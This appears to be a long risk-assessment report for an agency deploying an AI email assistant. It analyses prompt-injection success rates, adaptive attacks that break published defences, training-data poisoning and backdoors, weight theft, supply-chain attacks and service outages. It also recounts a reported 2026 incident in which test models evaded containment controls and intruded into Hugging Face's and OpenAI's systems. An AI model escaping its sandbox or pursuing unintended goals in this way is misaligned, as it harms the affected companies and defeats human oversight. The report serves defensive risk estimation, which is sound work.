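- 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 divided by 1.8 million).
- 12.7% is the overall rate in the paper, which divides successes by user sessions rather than attempts.
- 100% is the rate by behaviour, because every model gave in to every kind of attack goal at least once.

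An AI system first judged each submission, and human experts could review appeals. This may have pushed the rate up slightly, because participants had good reason to appeal when the AI wrongly rejected an attack but not when it wrongly accepted one.

Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. This is a concern for the email assistant, which strangers can reach only through content.

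The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one query per targeted behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they produced close to 100% on most models. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly if they had worked on a more robust model. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

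These numbers measure what skilled people can do with instant feedback and a financial reward, not how often anyone would attack a public agency. The models are also now well over a year old. Gray Swan has continued to run such contests, including one on indirect prompt injection described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the October 2026 version offers $300,000 in prizes.

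### Many attempts at one target

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is therefore quite weak against an attacker who can try 100 times.

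But attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be badly wrong. Some developers publish results for several numbers of attempts, so we can check its predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for two newer models. The last column below shows the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

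| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rate is below the prediction every time, although the last two predictions are rough because the single-attempt rates are rounded.

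One likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 10 systems in 100 each have a 10% chance of falling to any given attempt, and the other 90 are immune. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each system, almost certainly only those 10 will have fallen, rather than the roughly 63 expected if every system had a 1% chance per attempt. The average doesn't tell the owner of one of the 100 systems much, because that system is either nearly certain to fall or immune. The owner has to test that system to find out which.

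Attempts may also be copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated attack tools, used on the same small model, found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested it with attacks it hadn't seen. The version trained on the larger collection did worse: attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. A supplier that says it has tested against thousands of attacks may therefore have tested against only a handful of different ones.

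An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. The independence formula then underestimates the likelihood of success.

### What zero successes can rule out

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero.

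If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%, and to treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. The answer is approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial and no attack succeeded, the test rules out success rates above about 2.3%. At a 2.3% rate, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so the test can't exclude a serious weakness. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

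Those trials also have to resemble the attacks the system will face. Testing three thousand rewordings of one attack could show that it doesn't work, but would give almost no evidence about whether a new attack would work.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had typically tested them with a fixed list of known attacks or with automated attacks that weren't designed for that defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

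They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. These are some of their results for prompt injection:

| Kind of defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt (two defences) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks (four defences) | – | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

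On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human participants succeeded every time as a group, where the group counted as successful if at least one person succeeded.

The study is strong evidence that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks means very little. It doesn't show that an ordinary attacker would succeed 95% of the time, because the team assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, in the tests of filters, gave the automated attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone emailing an agency would normally have no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defences work rather than how hard they are to break, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

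A defence can also cause harm. Help Net Security describes a test in which a filter blocked almost all attacks by discarding any suspicious document, but the agent then finished its user's real task only 16% of the time. Such a filter could make the email assistant less likely to leak information but more likely to leave mail unanswered.

### Results for recent models

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which are reports released alongside a new model, but the contents vary widely. VentureBeat compared the documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, in some cases for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google gave no results.

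The figures below come from several tests of attacks hidden in content. Schneier reports the three from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, a report on a small news site, gives the October result for that model's successor. The last two figures are from Gray Swan's public tracker of safety tests, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

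| Model | Who published the result | What it measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Average success rate | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Share not resisted | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
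| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attacks | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates of 3.77% and 20.0%. Both could be correct, because the tests used different attacks and counted success differently. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages apply to its test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

The source of the numbers also matters, because some come from the companies whose models were tested. Anthropic published a comparison in which its own model came first. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, Anthropic had developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks but only 28 scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) says OpenAI also uses GPT-Red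 to make its models more robust, so the result may partly reflect earlier exposure to the same attacker.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more independent. The firm says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls the findings, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's results range so widely, from 2.3% to 94.3%, that an agency's choice of model could easily matter more than anything else it does to stop injections from working.

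The success rate of attacks on a model also depends on its task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 78.6% of attacks on the graphical interface succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. None of these results is a good estimate of the rate for an assistant that reads email.

### When two success rates can be compared

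Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more precise account of what goes wrong in such comparisons. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, in the same way that a survival rate in a medical trial estimates patients' chances in general. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions:

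- **Conceptual coherence.** The underlying probabilities have to be ones that it makes sense to compare.
- **Measurement validity.** Each test has to measure its own probability accurately.

Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% for the newer method and 31% for the older one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the newer method, under various settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. They generated only one final response with the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. So the newer method could have looked much better because it had more tries.

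Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could make an attack succeed. They sent unaltered harmful requests to an older model 50 times each, with its responses set to be unusually random, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison isn't exact either, but it suggests that some sophisticated attacks work little better than repeating the request.

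The second condition often fails because of the judge. Suppose the judge correctly recognises a share *TPR* of real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly accepts a share *FPR* of failures (the false positive rate). If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is

*TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

In one of the paper's illustrations, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured rates are 60% and 46%.

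The formula implies that even a small judging error can greatly inflate the measured rate for the safest models. If attacks truly succeed 0.2% of the time and the judge mistakes 1% of failures for successes, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, and most of the recorded successes will be errors. A judge that misses real successes would make the model look safer than it is. Results near zero are therefore believable only if people check a good sample of both the recorded successes and the recorded failures, as Nasr and colleagues did for their successful attacks.

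Someone who only wants to know whether an attack is possible doesn't need any of this. One genuine success is enough to prove that.

### From a success rate to a yearly likelihood

The agency needs to know how likely a leak is over its three-year period. Even a perfect success rate gives only part of the answer, because it doesn't include how often anyone attacks. A simple model can combine the two. Let *λ* be the average number of serious attack campaigns per year, *q* the chance that a campaign succeeds before someone stops it, and *T* the number of years. If campaigns arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one success is

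*P* = 1 − e^(−*λqT*)

Suppose the agency expects two campaigns a year, each of 15 attempts, and chooses a model against which 2% of such campaigns succeed. Over three years, the chance of at least one successful injection is about 11%, which is Unlikely on the Australian scale. If 20% of campaigns succeeded, the chance would be about 70%, or Likely. It would also be about 70% if the agency kept the better model but faced 20 campaigns a year. An error in the estimate of *λ*, the number of campaigns a year, therefore matters as much as an error in the success rate, and laboratories can't measure *λ*.

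The likelihood of an attack depends on exposure and motive. The email assistant would be less exposed if it read only messages from applicants with a verified account, because fewer people could attack it and they would be easier to trace. Motive depends partly on what the files are worth to a thief, a stalker or a journalist, and partly on the cost of an attack, which is very low by email. An attacker with no particular interest in this agency could send the same text to thousands of organisations that use the same model.

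The number of attempts in a campaign depends partly on detection. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can serve as an early warning. If an attacker keeps trying, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of leading the agency to shut the attack down, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

*q* = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

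With a 1% chance of success per attempt and no detection, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the agency catches 5% of failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught, *q*, drops to about 17%. If it catches 20%, *q* drops to about 5%. Modest monitoring can therefore help a lot, provided someone reads the alerts and can stop the assistant from sending mail. The calculation is too optimistic if the attacker practises elsewhere. Anyone who can buy access to the same model can refine an attack privately and email the agency only once it works, so the agency would see none of the failures.

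An attack can also succeed in a test without causing the leak the agency is rating. An injection might make the assistant write a strange reply without exposing any files, so *q* should count only attacks that would cause the leak. The best way to estimate *q* is to test the assistant itself, with its real permissions and made-up case files, using testers who know how it works and can adapt their attacks.

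The agency's own logs can help estimate *λ*. If a year of careful monitoring turns up no campaigns, the true rate is probably no more than three a year, by a version of the rule of three, as long as the monitoring would have noticed them. At three campaigns a year, the chance of a successful injection over three years would be about 16% if each campaign had a 2% chance of success, and about 83% if each had a 20% chance. The assessor who chose Unlikely would have a reasonable case at the 2% rate, but at 20% even the colleague who chose Possible might have rated the likelihood too low.

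## Attacks on training data, model weights and suppliers

A prompt injection reaches the email assistant through its inbox, where the agency can watch for it. Attackers could also act outside the agency, by tampering with the model's training data, stealing the model from its developer, or breaking into a company that supplies part of the system. The agency would see very little of this in its own logs, so evidence of how likely these attacks are has to come from research and other organisations' incident reports.

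### Poisoning the training data

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of getting text into a future model's training data. An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks that make AI different from other software.

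Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This implied that large models were hard to attack, because 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. To each model's training data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also tried half and double the usual amount of text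 for the two smaller sizes, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The team measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents finished with rises above 200.

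The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is easy to work out how many an attacker would need under the old assumption:

| Model | Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | About 7,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 15 trillion tokens | About 9 million | Unknown |

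For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The minimum could be below 250, because the main experiments included no tests between 100 and 250 documents.

Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen data set. The resulting backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

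The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial models, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow. The backdoors in the models trained from scratch only made them write gibberish, which is a nuisance. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the main training data survives the safety training that developers do afterwards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, though by different amounts in different runs.

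### How a fixed number changes the likelihood rating

If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, the work grows in proportion to the data set, and an assessor can reasonably rate the largest models as the hardest to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the likelihood of success should rise with the size of the data set. The attacker's work stays the same, while a larger data set draws on more of the web and so offers more places to plant the documents.

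The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could always have made that page longer. The obstacle may not be very large, though. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model.

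An assessor can break the likelihood of harm into four steps:

*P* = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

Here *a* is the chance that someone tries to poison the model, *b* is the chance that enough poisoned documents get in, *c* is the chance that the backdoor survives later training, and *d* is the chance that someone triggers it in the system being rated. The last three are conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

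The study mostly affects *b*. Suppose an assessor had put *a* at 50%, *b* at 0.1%, *c* at 10% and *d* at 50%, which gives a result of 0.0025%. *d* is high because anyone can email the trigger to the agency's assistant. If the study persuades the assessor to raise *b* to 20%, the result is 200 times higher but still 0.5%, which is Rare on the Australian scale. If backdoors also always survived later training, *c* would be 100% and the result would be 5%, just enough for Unlikely. These inputs are invented, but they show that the assessor would learn a lot from a good study of whether backdoors survive later training.

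Changing the likelihood from Rare to Unlikely wouldn't affect the agency's rating, because a backdoor that leaked many case files would be a Major event, which the Australian matrix rates Medium at either likelihood. If the whole government used the model, the consequence might be Severe, and the same change would raise the rating from Medium to High.

The model's developer is much better placed than the agency to reduce this risk, because it can inspect the training data before training and the model afterwards. The agency mostly has to ask the developer what it does, and also needs a plan for replacing a poisoned model because it can't repair a model it doesn't own.

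Attackers can also corrupt the assistant's reference data. An applicant who submits a false document is almost certain to get it into a case file, and the assistant may rely on it the next time it drafts a reply. This attack needs no access to training data and is much more likely than a backdoor, but it usually affects only one case.

### Stealing the weights

An attacker who wants an exact copy of a private model has to get into the developer's systems, or persuade an insider to help, and copy the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so their theft should be easier to notice than the theft of a short document.

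Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which RAND cites as an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only knowledge of its architecture, which is easier to steal than the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also run it with no monitoring or restrictions, and the stolen copy keeps working even if the developer changes its passwords.

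Most of the damage from a theft of the model's weights would fall on the developer, and on the public if the model had dangerous abilities. The weights wouldn't contain the agency's case files unless the provider had trained the model on them. The agency would still be somewhat worse off, because the thief could practise prompt injections where the provider couldn't see them. The agency might rate the consequence for itself as Minor, while the developer could rate the same theft as Severe.

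There are few public cases from which to estimate likelihood. In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Two leaks are too few to estimate a yearly rate, especially since a developer might not notice a theft or might choose not to announce it.

RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, to estimate how feasible each kind of attack would be for each class of attacker. The report covered 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The scores are useful for finding gaps in a defence, but they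 don't predict how often anyone will attempt an attack.

### Security levels named after attackers

RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
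| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper that sets out detailed requirements for the top level, cautiously describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

The likelihood of theft depends on who tries to steal the model as well as on its security level, which rates only the defence. Suppose a developer at SL3 faces 20 criminal campaigns a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and one state operation every five years with a 50% chance. Criminals would account for 0.02 expected thefts a year and the state for 0.1. Better protection against criminals could therefore reduce the total by at most a sixth, even though criminals make nearly all of the attempts.

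RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to the research ideas behind AI models, identifying 44 kinds of attack and defining five levels of protection. Ideas are much harder to contain than weights because an engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation.

Developers have mostly set their own security targets. Several publish policies under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", which RAND describes as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements. A more dangerous model is supposed to get stronger protection. Outsiders can't easily check these policies. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, includes an estimate of the companies' security levels, but the speaker warns that the real levels aren't public.

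### What the EU's code requires

The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". According to Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only 5 to 15 companies worldwide had one when the institute wrote its guide.

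The code, whose full text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to write a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. This approach is close to RAND's, and the code suggests RAND's report as one of the standards a company can use to explain its measures to the EU's AI Office.

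But the code doesn't specify a level. One company could decide that it expects attacks by foreign governments and another that it doesn't, and both could claim to meet the code. The AI Office can compare their reasons, because it receives a report on each model, but a customer such as the agency may not be able to.

The code requires companies to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and limit how quickly anyone can extract data through the interfaces that reach them. Companies must also run background checks on staff who could get access, isolate the model so that it can't copy itself out, and check training data for signs of tampering. A company can use an alternative measure if it achieves the same objective.

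An assessor could easily miss that a model is exempt from all of these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but it makes less sense for tampering, because poisoned data in an exempt model could still harm everyone who uses it. More private models will qualify for the exemption as the best downloadable models improve.

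### Imitating a model through its outputs

Someone who can't steal a model can try to imitate it by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. An imitator needs only accounts, money and a model to train, but gets an approximation of the original.

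Anthropic made the largest public allegation of distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company says that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and that this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time its article was published. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) gives the same figures as Anthropic's statement, so news coverage adds little independent support. Fortune (2026) also raises the question of where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins.

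Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only the number of exchanges, not how much the rival models improved. They still suggest that a provider of a leading model should rate attempts at imitation as Likely or Almost certain. Theft of the weights should not get the same rating, because it requires a break-in. An assessor who records both as "model theft" will probably overestimate the likelihood of weight theft or underestimate that of imitation.

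If someone imitates its provider's model, the agency faces almost no direct consequence. The consequence would be greater if the agency bought the imitation, because a model trained to copy another's answers may lack the original's safeguards, and test results for the original wouldn't apply to it.

### Packages, repositories and hosting

The agency's assistant also depends on software that neither the agency nor the model's developer wrote. An attacker can tamper with three main kinds of supply.

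Software packages are ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. An attacker who steals the password of someone who maintains a popular package can publish a harmful version, which automatic updates may then install in many systems. The harmful code usually has the same access as the software around it, which in the assistant's case could include every case file.

Model repositories are websites where people share models and data. An attacker may not need to break into anything, because a convincing imitation of a trusted publisher can be enough. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI page on Hugging Face, the best-known such site, that spread software for stealing passwords and other private information. CipherWatch, a small security news site, reports that 244,000 users received the software, though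 the number who ran it could be considerably lower. Hugging Face removed the page after the security firm HiddenLayer reported it.

One such attack can lead to another. CipherWatch advises victims to warn their security team if the infected computer held credentials for publishing packages, since a thief could use those credentials to tamper with software that other people trust.

Hosting companies run the model and often process everything the customer sends to it. An intruder at the agency's host could read emails and case files without breaking into the agency's network. A host is likely to have a better security team than a small agency, but it is a more valuable target.

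Depending on many suppliers raises the likelihood that at least one will have a problem. If the agency has 20 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach per year, the chance of at least one breach over three years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Most of those breaches wouldn't harm the agency, so under these assumptions 45% is an upper limit on the chance of harm from a serious supplier breach. The agency still has to estimate what share of breaches would affect it.

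The government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells organisations to carry out due diligence on outside suppliers and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Limiting permissions still helps when due diligence misses a weakness that the supplier doesn't know about.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face suffered a more serious incident two months later, this time in its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure by an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services.

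Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, reports that the company had also verified that its published packages were clean. On 20 July it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data.

According to IT Brief Australia, Hugging Face uses a language model to separate important signals in its security records from routine activity, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. Its staff then used AI agents to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 log entries. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safeguards on leading commercial models blocked some of this analysis, so the company switched to another model, GLM.

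noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the dates. The first action was early on 9 July and the last was on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The intrusion therefore lasted about four and a half days. Anyone who relied on the public disclosure learned of it a week after it began.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident had occurred while it was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several of its own models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

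OpenAI did not realise at first that it had caused the breach. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the models had also accessed other companies' systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended.

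OpenAI's 37-page report of 26 August is the main source for those earlier events. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore good evidence about the breach but much weaker evidence about how long the problem had been developing.

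In its report, OpenAI commits to stronger network controls around its research, tighter isolation of running models, regular automated security tests, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. It also claims that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the breach is stronger evidence about how developers test models than about the products an agency would buy.

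An estimate of likelihood based on attackers' motives would have missed this breach, because it came from another company's test and not from a criminal or government that had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The breach is also hard to classify under the usual definitions of security and resilience, because the models' actions were an attack from Hugging Face's point of view but an accident from OpenAI's. Suppliers that run or store AI models now have to consider both attacks and accidents.

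For organisations that download models, the most important finding is the lack of evidence of tampering. A loss of internal data mainly harms the supplier, whereas a harmful change to a popular model or package could have spread to very many users before anyone noticed. The two outcomes need separate consequence ratings, even though the same break-in could lead to either.

### Why supplier risks occur together

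To illustrate NIST's warning about correlated failures, suppose 1,000 agencies each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, about 20 agencies will have one in a typical year, and the number will almost always be between 10 and 30. If all the risk comes from one shared supplier, each agency's likelihood is still 2% and the average is still 20 breaches a year, but there will be no breaches in 98 years out of 100 and 1,000 in each of the other two.

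Most real agencies have some risks of their own and some that they share. Let *s* be the yearly chance of a shared supplier breach that harms every customer, and *i* the chance of a separate breach at any one agency. An agency's total chance is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *i*)

With *s* at 2% and *i* at 3%, this is 4.9%. The chance that two particular agencies both have a breach in the same year is

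*s* + (1 − *s*)*i*²

or about 2.1%. So if one of them has a breach, there is a 42% chance that the other does too, compared with 4.9% if their risks were independent.

An agency that fills in the Australian form for its own system will miss this risk, because none of the eight categories covers how many other agencies would be affected at the same time. Someone in central government has to tally the suppliers that agencies share. The consequence can be worse than the sum of the separate breaches, because every agency will want help from the same supplier and the same few security firms in the same week.

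Shared suppliers also weaken backup plans. If the email assistant can switch to a second model provider, a single failure could still disable both providers if they rent servers from the same hosting company or use the same software package. Multiplying the two providers' individual probabilities of failure would then underestimate the chance of losing both. The agency may have to ask several layers of suppliers to find out whether the providers share a dependency. Having staff answer the email by hand is slower, but a breach at a model provider is much less likely to disable that fallback.

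## How often generative AI services fail, and for how long

If the agency plans to have staff answer email by hand whenever the assistant stops, it needs to know how often that will happen and how long it will last. Outages are common and the main providers publish records of them, so this is easier to estimate than the likelihood of an attack. The records need careful reading, though, because a service can fail in three ways:

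- In a full outage, nobody gets an answer.
- In partial service, answers arrive slowly, some requests fail, or one model stops while the others keep working.
- In a silent loss of quality, the service answers every request at normal speed, but the answers are worse.

### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time that a service works. An availability of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime over 30 days.

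Two averages determine it. Mean time between failures (*MTBF*) is the average working time from the end of one failure to the start of the next. Mean time to repair (*MTTR*) is the average length of a failure. Availability is then

*A* = *MTBF* ÷ (*MTBF* + *MTTR*)

A service that works for 199 hours on average and then takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99.5%, and so does one that fails every 200 days and stays down for a day. The hour-long outage would barely trouble the agency, but the day-long one would leave a day's mail unanswered, so an availability figure isn't enough to rate consequence.

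If a system needs several components at once, and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

*A* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ

If a service needs three components that fail independently and are each available 99.5% of the time, the service is available 98.5% of the time, with about 10.7 hours of downtime in 30 days. Adding another required component lowers the service's availability unless that component never fails or fails only when another one does.

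### What the outage records show

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. These are their results for four of the eight services:

| Service | Median time to resolve an incident | Median time between incidents | Mean availability |
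|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 1.99 days | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 2.04 days | 99.66% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.09 days | 99.92% |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 1.74 days | 99.84% |

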